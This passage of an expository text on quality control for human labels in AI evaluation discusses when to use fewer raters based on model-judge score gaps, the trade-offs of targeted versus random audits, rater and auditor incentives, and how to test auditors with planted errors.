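| Gap between the model's scores | Listeners | Readers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Narrowest fifth | 52% | 49% |
| Widest fifth | 76% | 78% |

Broukhim and colleagues propose using two raters for the fifth of prompts with the widest gaps (more than 9 points for audio or 23 for text) and three for the rest. This cuts the rating cost by a third for the prompts with two raters and by about 7 percent overall, since 100 prompts would need 280 ratings instead of 300.

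The figures measure agreement with the panel, not accuracy, and each single rating was part of the panel it was compared with. If a developer applied the rule to answers about a video, a fluent answer with an invented event could impress both the model judge and the raters. The judge would give it a much higher score, so fewer people would rate it.

A third rater would help little there if all three judge the answer by its wording. Such items need an audit against the video, so the developer shouldn't skip the audit because of a wide gap.

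### Random and targeted audits

Auditors find more errors if they concentrate on suspicious labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the developer can audit 100. A random audit will find about five errors. If a model flags 100 labels and 25 of those are wrong, auditing the flagged labels will find all 25.

The other 900 labels still contain 25 errors, and the targeted audit provides no information about them. If the model flags labels that differ from its own, the remaining errors will be those where the model and the rater gave the same wrong label.

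Targeting audits also changes raters' incentives. A rater who learns that audits fall mainly on hour-long videos, or on labels submitted in under a minute, can check only the long videos and wait a minute before submitting unchecked labels for the rest. If a rater knows that certain items are never audited, *s* is zero for those items and no penalty makes checking them worthwhile.

A developer could use 70 of the 100 audits on flagged labels and 30 on a random sample of the rest. The flagged group would yield 17 or 18 errors. The random group would have only a 57 percent chance of containing even one, so a single batch would provide little evidence about the unflagged labels. After ten batches, the developer would have 300 random audits with about eight expected errors, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate among unflagged labels.

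Playback logs allow a cheaper audit, because software can check at almost no cost per label whether each rater played the passage needed to judge the answer. The developer has to know where that passage is, but one person can locate it for all the raters who judge the same answers. Raters who expect this check on every item have a strong reason to play the passage, though not necessarily to pay attention to it.

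### Who checks the auditor

Gao and colleagues assume that trusted evaluators may make random mistakes but have no bias. But an auditor of long videos has the same temptation as the rater to skip footage, because watching takes just as long the second time.

An auditor's random mistakes weaken the incentive to check. If the auditor gives the wrong verdict with probability *ε*, whether the label is right or wrong, the benefit of checking is multiplied by 1 − 2*ε*. In the example where a one-minute check needs an audit rate of 25 percent, an auditor who is wrong 10 percent of the time raises the required rate to 31 percent, and one who is wrong 30 percent of the time raises it to 63 percent.

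An auditor's bias towards fluent answers is worse. If the auditor also judges answers by their wording, the table for two raters applies. A rater who checks then matches the auditor 34 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for one who doesn't, so the audit penalises the raters who watched the video. Full review has the same weakness, because a reviewer who approves every label without looking adds cost but no accuracy.

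The prevalence effect applies to auditors too. If 5 percent of labels are wrong, an auditor who misses a fifth of errors needs to check 74 labels for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, compared with 59 for an auditor who misses none.

A developer can test an auditor by adding wrongly labeled answers to the auditor's sample and counting how many of the wrong labels the auditor accepts. Some should be answers with planted errors that are labeled correct, and others should be correct answers labeled incorrect. The developer already knows the right answers, so they can score the auditor without watching the video again. A third person brought in to audit the auditor would need checking too. The auditor should judge each answer before seeing the rater's label, because otherwise they can just agree with it.

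As with raters, planted errors will probably make auditors look better than they are. For a second estimate of auditors' accuracy, the developer can have two of them independently check a small share of the real labels, then pay a third person to watch only the passages where they disagree.
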